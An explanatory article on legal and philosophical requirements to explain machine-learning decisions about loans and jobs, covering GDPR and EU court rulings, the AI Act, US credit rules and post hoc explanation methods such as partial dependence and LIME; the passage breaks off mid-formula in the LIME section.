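# Explanation requirements for high-stakes machine-learning decisions, and why they depend on model fit

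## Why people ask for reasons when a model helps decide

Explanation requirements are laws and professional norms that oblige an organisation to say why a machine-learning model produced a particular output about a person. They concern high-stakes decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or a medical treatment. Employers already use models to screen job applications before a recruiter reads any, lenders and insurers use them to assess customers, and courts in the United States and Britain consult them on bail and sentencing, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) report in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. Computer scientists develop methods for producing explanations in a field called explainable AI (XAI), while lawyers and philosophers dispute who owes explanations to whom.

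An explanation of this sort describes a model, and it describes the person or the world they live in only as well as the model matches that world.

### One loan application

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 old loans. Each record lists some facts about the borrower, called features, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender's data scientists set aside 10,000 records as held-out data and run a learning algorithm on the other 40,000. The algorithm searches for a function, called the model, that predicts labels from features with as little error as possible. People choose the features and labels, but they don't write the function themselves.

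FICO, the American credit-scoring company, fits its models by logistic regression, according to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The method adds up points and converts the sum, *z*, into a probability of default, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose everyone starts at −3.0, a debt ratio (the share of available credit in use) above 40% adds 0.9, each late payment adds 0.5, and accounts younger than three years on average add 0.4. A new applicant has the high ratio, the young accounts and two late payments. Her sum is −0.7, so her score is an estimated 33% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone with a score above 20%, so it refuses her.

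A manager chose the 20% threshold. Lowering it turns away more people who would have repaid, and raising it approves more loans that go bad. The lender can count both kinds of mistake on the 10,000 held-out records. It can also use those records to check whether the model is calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about a third of the borrowers given a 33% risk of default did default. These results apply to new applicants only if the new applicants resemble the old ones. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a home pregnancy test, which might perform differently on middle-aged women if its makers had tested it only on teenagers. Such a mismatch is usually called distribution shift.

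In a fully automatic system, software compares the 33% score with the 20% threshold and sends the letter, much as a spam filter discards a message. In other systems, the score goes to an officer, who decides. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish the classifier's output from the consequential decision, which a person makes after consulting that output. For example, a program may classify a scan as "malignant", and a doctor then decides whether to order more tests. The distinction matters legally in Europe, where special rules apply to automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement.

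A model that is meant only to advise may in practice decide most cases. If a loan officer departs from the model's score in 3 files out of 1,000, the other 997 applicants get the outcome the model would have produced alone, and if one of them asks her for reasons, she may have little to offer beyond the score. High agreement doesn't prove that she simply defers to the model, since she may have checked every file and found the model right. One would have to know whether she had information the model lacked, and whether her employer gave her the time and authority to act on it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh describes how Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009 and brought in a model called IMPACT to rate teachers. The ratings were only an input to decisions about firing, but teachers who lost their jobs still could not find anyone able to tell them why.

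### The world, the model and the explanation

The sentence "we refused you because of two late payments" involves three things that people often confuse. The data-generating process is whatever actually makes borrowers repay or default, such as wages, illness, divorce and the lender's own collection practices, and nobody has written it down. The model is a function that approximates this process from records. The explanation is a short account, for a human reader, of why the model produced 33% for this applicant.

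An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes the model. Fidelity is easy to achieve for the formula above, because the whole calculation fits on one line. For models with millions of interacting parameters, a separate program typically produces a post hoc explanation by querying the model and fitting a simpler model to its outputs. The simpler model can misrepresent the original. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that some risk of this is inherent in the method, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and nobody would then need the original.

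A model's fit is how closely it matches the data-generating process, and an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that fits poorly. For example, only one of the lender's branches might have recorded late payments carefully, in a town where borrowers defaulted because the main employer had closed and they had lost their jobs. The algorithm would find late payments and defaults together and give late payments a weight they don't deserve anywhere else. The explanation "Two late payments added a full point to your sum" would then be exactly true of the model but misleading about the applicant. Testing on the held-out records would not expose the fault, because they come from the same archive. A developer who read the explanation might notice it, so a faithful explanation of a bad model can still be useful.

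People may still need reasons from a model that does well on held-out data. Lipton describes a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures. He also notes that in a simple linear model, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A patient who reads either coefficient as advice about vaccination is treating it as a causal effect, but the designers fitted the model only to predict.

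### Four readers

A refused applicant wants reasons so that she can strengthen her next application or contest a false premise behind the refusal. The loan officer wants to know when to overrule the score. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 survey of users' needs, says explanations should help such decision-makers form appropriate trust, which has to include distrust in cases where the score is unreliable. Developers look for faults, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, feature selection and better training data among their uses for explanations. Regulators, auditors and courts check whether decisions are legal. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the related example of safety certifiers, who need to know what steps were taken to verify and validate the system.

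Suppose the lender gives the applicant, the loan officer, the developer and the court the same explanation, "high debt ratio, two late payments, young accounts". The applicant can at least check the late payments against her bank statements, but she can't tell that without them her estimate would have been 15% and the lender would have approved her. The officer already has those facts on file and would rather know whether the model tends to err on people with short credit histories, which a single case can't show. The developer needs to see the pattern over thousands of cases. So does a court that suspects discrimination, because the absence of race and sex from a list of features proves little when other features can stand in for them. The full test record might satisfy the court, but it would be almost useless to the applicant.

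The purposes can also conflict. Lipton notes that credit-seekers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a larger credit line while spending the same amount. If the applicant above does this and brings her ratio under 40%, her estimate drops to 17% and she gets the loan, though she is no better able to repay it. If enough people act on the same explanation, debt ratio can become a worse predictor of default, which makes the model less accurate.

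These four roles are a simplification. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) uses a different list (developers, users, deployers, affected parties) because it matches the roles in the European Union's AI Act. One person's needs can also change. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a doctor with a risk-assessment tool wants an overview when she first learns to use it and the reasoning about one patient when she treats that patient. Affected people also ask about more than their own case. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), they might expect to learn whether the system discriminates against certain groups. *Information That Matters* (2024), which studied people without AI expertise, points to the relevance of information about intention.

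### The case for giving reasons

The simplest argument for giving reasons is that they let people correct errors. Suppose a lender's model counts late payments against a loan applicant, but the payments belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant may know this, but the lender doesn't, and statistics on the model's overall accuracy won't reveal the mistake. She can point it out only if she learns that late payments counted.

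Vredenburgh bases a broader argument about fair procedure on an interest the paper calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules beforehand so that they can adapt their conduct, and they need to be able to hold decision-makers to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. For example, people can hardly avoid the credit market in a society where a decent life plan requires borrowing. Vredenburgh illustrates the problem with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer a charge that no one will state.

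Accountability is another reason to ask for explanations. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* treats responsibility as answerability, meaning that anyone who acts on another person must be able to give that person reasons, and so must know what she is doing. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a related concern among doctors, that it seems unfair to hold them liable for harm caused by an output they could not examine. But explaining the model covers only part of what an institution has to answer for. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) insist on linking explanation methods to explanations of the human decisions made during development. The 20% threshold is one of those decisions, and analysing the formula won't show why the manager didn't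 choose 35%, at which the applicant would have got her loan.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that these reasons don't establish a right to most kinds of explanation, because the explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to achieve the same good than some alternative. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right. The case of the namesake's late payments tests that claim. Access to her own file might serve her as well as an explanation if the file is short, but if it has hundreds of entries, she needs to know which ones mattered.

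### The opacity of human decision-makers

Loan officers and judges are hardly transparent themselves. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how much people can reveal about their own decisions. In an experiment that Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants gave sincere reasons for a choice they had never made. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to explanations of automated decisions, but they object to demands for the system's inner workings when we accept a few sentences from a human official on which factors counted and how much.

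One reply is to raise the standard for both people and models. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any institution that depends on informed self-advocacy, including opaque bureaucracies, so the failings of officials don't justify similar failings in software. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that models are as transparent as people, but argues that this is not enough. He says that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, and that we know from long experience what to expect of it. Models are built from many different data sets and for different goals, and they change quickly, so they may have hidden kinds of unfairness that no one has learned to look for.

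Peters argues that people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given. An officer who tells an applicant that late payments count against her has made a commitment of sorts. A program that generates explanations for a model does not influence the model in this way. This seems right as far as it goes, and Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason. A fixed model returns the same score every time for the same inputs, which no officer can match, but this makes it consistent with its own formula, and the applicant has only the stated reason to go by.

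Zerilli makes the standard more exact in a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He argues that an explanation in roughly the form of ordinary human reasons is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided that it also lets the reader track the system's behaviour. An explanation that names late payments fails this condition if changing the late payments would not change the score. The double-standard objection therefore counts against demands for every parameter of a network, but not against the demand for reasons that somebody can check.

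### Accuracy before reasons

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different objection from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain after half a century of use, but trials showed that both drugs helped. A persuasive explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory false. London argues that when causal knowledge is this patchy, choosing explainable models over more accurate ones harms patients. He wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks for which its makers have demonstrated its accuracy, and to test it against ordinary care before clinics adopt it.

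A readable explanation of a badly fitting model is no substitute for evidence that the model fits, but accuracy figures can be incomplete evidence. Lipton and London both discuss a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, apparently because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who could wait, it might withdraw the care that made the prediction true. London replies that the model was correct about risk under standard practice and that the mistake is using it for another purpose. That is a fair point, but the held-out patients with asthma had received the same aggressive care, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the danger. Someone who could see that asthma lowered the score would have had reason to be suspicious before any patient was harmed.

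The analogy with drugs also weakens when the decision distributes something scarce. A patient and her doctor want the same thing from a pill, but a loan applicant and a lender want different things from a credit score, and two patients competing for one bed have opposed interests in how a hospital ranks them. Partly for this reason, *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability.

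A lender that wanted to rely on London's argument would need to test its refusals in something like a drug trial. It cannot tell from its ordinary records whether the people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

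## What the law requires to be explained

A refused loan applicant's legal right to reasons, and what that right gives her, depend on where she applied. An American lender must give her its specific reasons whether a person or a program refused her. In the European Union, the main right covers far more than credit, but it applies only if no human had a meaningful part in the decision. The EU and Colorado have also passed laws on systems that merely influence a decision, though most of those duties start in 2027.

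### Decisions without a human under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

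Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the organisation to tell people, without waiting for a request, that it makes such decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request the same kind of information, including after the decision, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Scholars therefore argued for years over whether the GDPR gave people a right to have their own decision explained or only a right to a general description of the system.

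It was also unclear who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. In a German case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, had supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't have told her much, since it had only received the score. On 7 December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

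The ruling closed the gap, but it made a scoring company's duties depend on how its customers use the scores. The Court set no percentage for how often lenders had to follow a score for those duties to apply. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so an agency whose scores lenders follow in 997 of 1,000 cases would have trouble arguing that it only gives advice.

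### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest account of what the information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score.

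CK then tried to have the decision enforced, but the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She sued the city, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to say what information would be enough. The expert's list included the data about her used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

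In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The explanation must set out the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The organisation must explain the operations even if they are complicated.

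The Court suggested that for a profile like CK's it might be enough, for example, to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant from the previous section could be told, "We would have approved you with a debt ratio under 40%, or with no late payments, but not with older accounts alone." The applicant could do more with this than with the logistic formula. The Court left it to the Viennese court to decide whether such information was enough, but CK must in any case be able to tell which of her personal data the system used.

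The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the information was accurate, because it had good grounds to suspect errors. The information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice said that she could check her personal data for errors under the general right of access in Article 15. If the agency's account of the scoring might be untrue, she could demand the profile that the phone operator had actually received. If the result in that profile differed from the one the agency had reported to her, the agency would have to explain how it had produced the result it sent to the operator.

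The word "actually" therefore makes fidelity a legal requirement. A company cannot satisfy Article 15 with a plausible explanation of some other calculation. But the Court did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores, so she may depend on an authority or a court to establish that the company's explanation is true.

If an organisation considers the information a trade secret, or would have to reveal other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. The authority or court may still let the agency withhold its formula from CK.

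### The Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 that turns the abstract phrase "procedure and principles" into two kinds of explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). An organisation gives everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, for example while the person fills in an application form. It covers the categories of data the system may use and the overall weight of the factors. A person who asks also gets a specific explanation of the decision about her, including the data that counted, their weights in her case, and intermediate results such as a score or a risk category.

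The draft recommends presenting this in layers. The first screen would show the applicant the decision, its consequences, her rights and the data that mattered most, and she could click through to the details. The authority warns that showing weights, or what would have changed the outcome, may need to be supplemented with other information. It also cites an Amsterdam ruling against words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave a reader unsure what happened to her. An organisation that limits the explanation because it fears people will game the system must say concretely what the danger is, and must tell the applicant that it has limited the explanation and why. The text is a draft, on which the authority took comments until 26 May 2026.

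A good explanation does not make an unlawful automated decision lawful, as the same authority's case against Uber illustrates. In August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros for suspending drivers whom Uber's software flagged for suspected fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low customer ratings. The French data protection authority, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in decisions that cut off drivers' income. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint for more than 170 drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct from 2018 to 2022.

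Uber also failed to inform the drivers properly, for which the Dutch authority had already fined it 10 million euros in 2023. But telling a driver that his average rating had fallen below the minimum would not have given him access to someone who could reinstate him. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed the 825 million euro fine, so a court may still reduce or annul it.

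In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22's prohibition as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would give online lenders a stronger legal basis for automating decisions. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The present text applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

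### The AI Act's wider trigger

A lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a loan officer real authority over each application. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act still covers many of these decisions, because it applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment, access to public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance.

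The person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to explain such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For the loan applicant, this could include the officer's reasons and the manager's 20% threshold, which an account of the formula would leave out. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products such as medical devices, so a patient would often have to rely on the GDPR or on her doctor's ordinary duties.

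Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy measured in testing, known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. They must also describe any features of the system that help explain its output. A loan officer might learn from the instructions whether the model makes errors on people with short credit histories, but Article 13 gives the applicant no right to read them.

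In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This clearly covers Article 13, which is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, so the right arguably began in August 2026 as originally planned. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed chapter. A person who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore have to persuade a court that a system can count as high-risk before those rules apply. She would not need that argument for a fully automated decision, because Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation.

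From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive will also let consumers request a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their data, including the logic and risks of that processing. This right applies even if the decision isn't based solely on the processing.

### Britain's separate rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. As Mills & Reeve explain, a British company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to automate a significant decision, which EU law does not allow. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain subject to stricter conditions.

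The safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The company must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. She can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. The Act does not specify what that information must contain. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but are not bound by it.

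The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gives more detail in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, before these changes. The guidance describes several kinds of explanation an organisation might give. One sets out the reasons for the decision, another names the people responsible for the system, and another covers the data. A "safety and performance" explanation describes the steps taken to make the system accurate and reliable. The ICO presents the guidance as good practice, and an organisation can choose which kinds of explanation to prioritise.

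### Specific reasons for refusing credit in America

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, but its law on credit refusals is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, apply to human and automated refusals alike. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state the principal reasons or tell her she has a right to request them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she did not reach a qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal standards.

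*Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit, explicitly links the reasons a lender gives to the model it used. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If an officer overrules a passing score and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from her review. If the score neither clearly passes nor clearly fails and she refuses the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the score and her review. The commentary doesn't fix a number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

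Under American law, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can therefore comply without telling the applicant which way a factor would have to change to improve the application.

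Choosing the principal reasons also requires judgment. Under the commentary, a lender can use either of two methods, or any other that gives substantially similar results. It can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with all applicants. Under both methods, the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest short.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example tries both methods. Applicants who barely passed averaged 0.8 points of risk for debt ratio, 0.5 for late payments and 0.1 for young accounts, while all applicants averaged 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1.

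| Factor | Applicant's points | Excess over those who barely passed | Excess over all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debt ratio | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Late payments | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Young accounts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the same refusal by the same model, a lender that gives two reasons would write "late payments, young accounts" under the first method and "debt ratio, late payments" under the second. An applicant given the first list might wait for her accounts to age, which would bring her estimate down only to 25%, still above the threshold. Paying down her debt would have got her the loan, but debt ratio isn't on the first list.

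The bureau addressed opaque models in two circulars. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. As Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises it, a lender is not excused because its model is too complicated for the lender to identify the reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick reasons on the bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not match what the model had used.

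The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice (Federal Register, 2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives general grounds, chiefly that guidance should reduce compliance burdens and that the bureau was cutting back enforcement. It doesn't single out either circular as wrong in law. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026.

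The withdrawal leaves the main obligations in place, because they are in the regulation and its commentary. Appendix C of Regulation B, for instance, provides that a lender can't comply by checking the closest reason on the form if the model used a different one. Nothing there exempts complicated models. Federal enforcement is now less likely, but states, banking regulators and applicants can still bring cases.

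The bureau also amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the changes removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be discriminatory because of its results. They also narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. These changes do not cover the duty to give reasons. An applicant can therefore still learn that a factor counted against her, but she may find it harder to challenge the decision on the ground that the factor mainly disadvantages people of her race or sex.

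### Colorado and California from 2027

Outside credit, Americans who are turned down often have no right to be told why. Two states will change this for many decisions from 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can also have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human review.

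California's privacy regulator has narrower rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Companies must give notice before they use the technology, and people can often opt out. If a person asks, the company must explain the logic that produced their output and how it used that output to decide, though it need not reveal trade secrets. Because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial law covers, many loan applicants will still depend on Regulation B.

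### Whether the model must also be sound

All these laws require, in some form, a true account of how a decision was made. Whether anyone must show that the model was right to use those factors is a separate question. The lender's archive, for example, exaggerates the importance of late payments because only one branch recorded them carefully. Its notice still satisfies Regulation B by listing "late payments", because the model did score that factor.

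Regulation B does contain a test of soundness, and the wording is strict. It appears in the definition of an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, which the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* sets out in four conditions:

- The system must come from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
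- Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its makers must have developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it as necessary to keep its predictive ability.

A lender that buys a system must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough experience with them. The required revalidation could well expose the fault in the example, since new loans in other towns might show that late payments predict default less well than the model implies.

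However, the test matters only if the lender wants the system to consider an applicant's age, as BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains. A system that passes may score age directly, as long as it does not count being 62 or older against anyone. If the system fails, it is still lawful, but Regulation B classes it as "judgmental", the category for an officer's personal assessment. A lender that leaves age out can refuse people using an unvalidated model without breaking Regulation B, as long as it reports the model's reasons correctly and does not discriminate. Bank supervisors have their own expectations about models, but those give applicants no right to see any results.

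Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If the late payments belong to a namesake, the applicant can insist on a correction. It is much less clear how the principle applies to the score. If she repays after being given a 33% chance of default, that doesn't show the estimate was false, since two-thirds of people with that estimate should repay. The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from "statistical accuracy", meaning how often a system gets the answer right. It treats an output as a statistically informed guess that needn't be correct every time, though a system that performs badly enough may breach the separate duty to process data fairly.

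Recital 71 comes closer to requiring soundness, since it says that an organisation should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling and minimise the risk of errors. A recital can't create a duty on its own, but in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice included these procedures among the safeguards that must accompany a permitted automated decision. That gives a regulator a basis for demanding test results, but it doesn't oblige the organisation to send them to the person it has refused.

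Even the expert in Vienna did not ask for evidence of this kind. The list the expert wanted for CK contained other people's scores, but no record of whether they had paid their bills. CK could have used it to check that the agency had applied one formula consistently, but not whether the formula identified people who fail to pay 10 euros a month. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has raised this issue in recruitment, where it observes that outsiders can't see how some online assessments accurately predict whether a candidate suits a job. It also describes assessments that give the employer more detailed results than the candidate, who then has great difficulty defending herself against them.

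The AI Act goes furthest in making soundness a condition of using a system. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. Another article requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. This requirement is directly relevant to the lender with one careful branch. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy figure, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. These duties start in December 2027. Deployers and regulators receive the resulting evidence, while the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

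American state laws depend less on whether a model is sound. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required companies to carry out impact assessments that included performance measures, but the law that replaced it dropped that requirement. California has one rule that depends on whether the system works. Under it, employers and schools can refuse to let people opt out of an automated assessment for hiring or admission only if the technology "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rule sets no standard for how well the technology has to work.

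## How explanation tools work

Five post hoc explanation methods are common for models too complicated to read directly, such as a neural network or an average of several hundred decision trees: partial dependence, permutation importance, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. All five feed inputs to the model and record its outputs. Only permutation importance also uses the true outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid. The other four therefore give the same explanation of a model whether its predictions are right or wrong.

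### A model small enough to check by hand

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, used a short formula to generate artificial data. Here the same formula can serve as an imaginary lender's model:

*f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ − 5x₁x₂

Let x₁ be the share of an applicant's past payments that were late, and x₂ the length of her borrowing record on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Assume that applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features, and that the two features are unrelated.

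No real lender would use this formula, but like many real models, it contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The score changes with x₂ at a rate of 1 − 5x₁, so a longer record helps people who pay late less than a fifth of the time and hurts those who pay late more often.

One applicant has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Her score is 0.01 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.46, so the lender refuses her. The average score is 1/3 + 1/2 − 5/4 = −0.417, so she scored much higher than most applicants and only just missed the threshold.

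### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. The program takes a set of real records, sets the chosen feature to the same value *v* in all of them, leaves everything else alone and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for other values of *v*. For feature *j* and *n* records, the formula is

PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, the other features of record *i*)

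In the example, the curve for record length is 1/3 − 1.5x₂. It slopes downwards because a longer record lowers the score of most applicants. For the applicant above, however, a longer record raises the score.

Averaging can even hide an effect completely. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which one feature raised the outcome by 6 per unit in half the cases and lowered it by 6 in the other half. A model they trained on these data had an almost flat partial dependence curve for that feature. They recommend drawing a separate curve for each person as well. The refused applicant's own curve for record length would be a line with a slope of +0.5.

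### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions suffer when it loses the information in one feature. The program needs held-out records with their true outcomes. It measures the model's error, shuffles one column so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

PIⱼ = error after shuffling feature *j* − error before shuffling

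If real outcomes follow the lender's formula apart from random noise, shuffling late payments raises the mean squared error by 0.73 and shuffling record length raises it by 0.72, so the model relies on the two features about equally. These figures describe the model's performance over everyone. They don't show whether a feature raised or lowered one person's score, so they can't be used to explain a refusal.

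If the outcomes had nothing to do with either feature, both figures would be about zero, but the results of the other four methods would not change. Molnar and colleagues demonstrate the difference by training a model on a small sample with 20 features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. The model learned patterns that were there by chance. On new data, permutation importance rated every feature irrelevant, but Shapley values showed that the model was using many of them. Both results were correct. A developer who wants to know which features help the model predict needs permutation importance. Permutation importance would mislead a lender that had to report the factors its model "actually considered or scored", as the commentary on Regulation B requires.

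### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model around one person with a simple formula. The program invents people who resemble her, obtains the model's score for each, and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then fits a straight-line formula to those scores, choosing the numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimise

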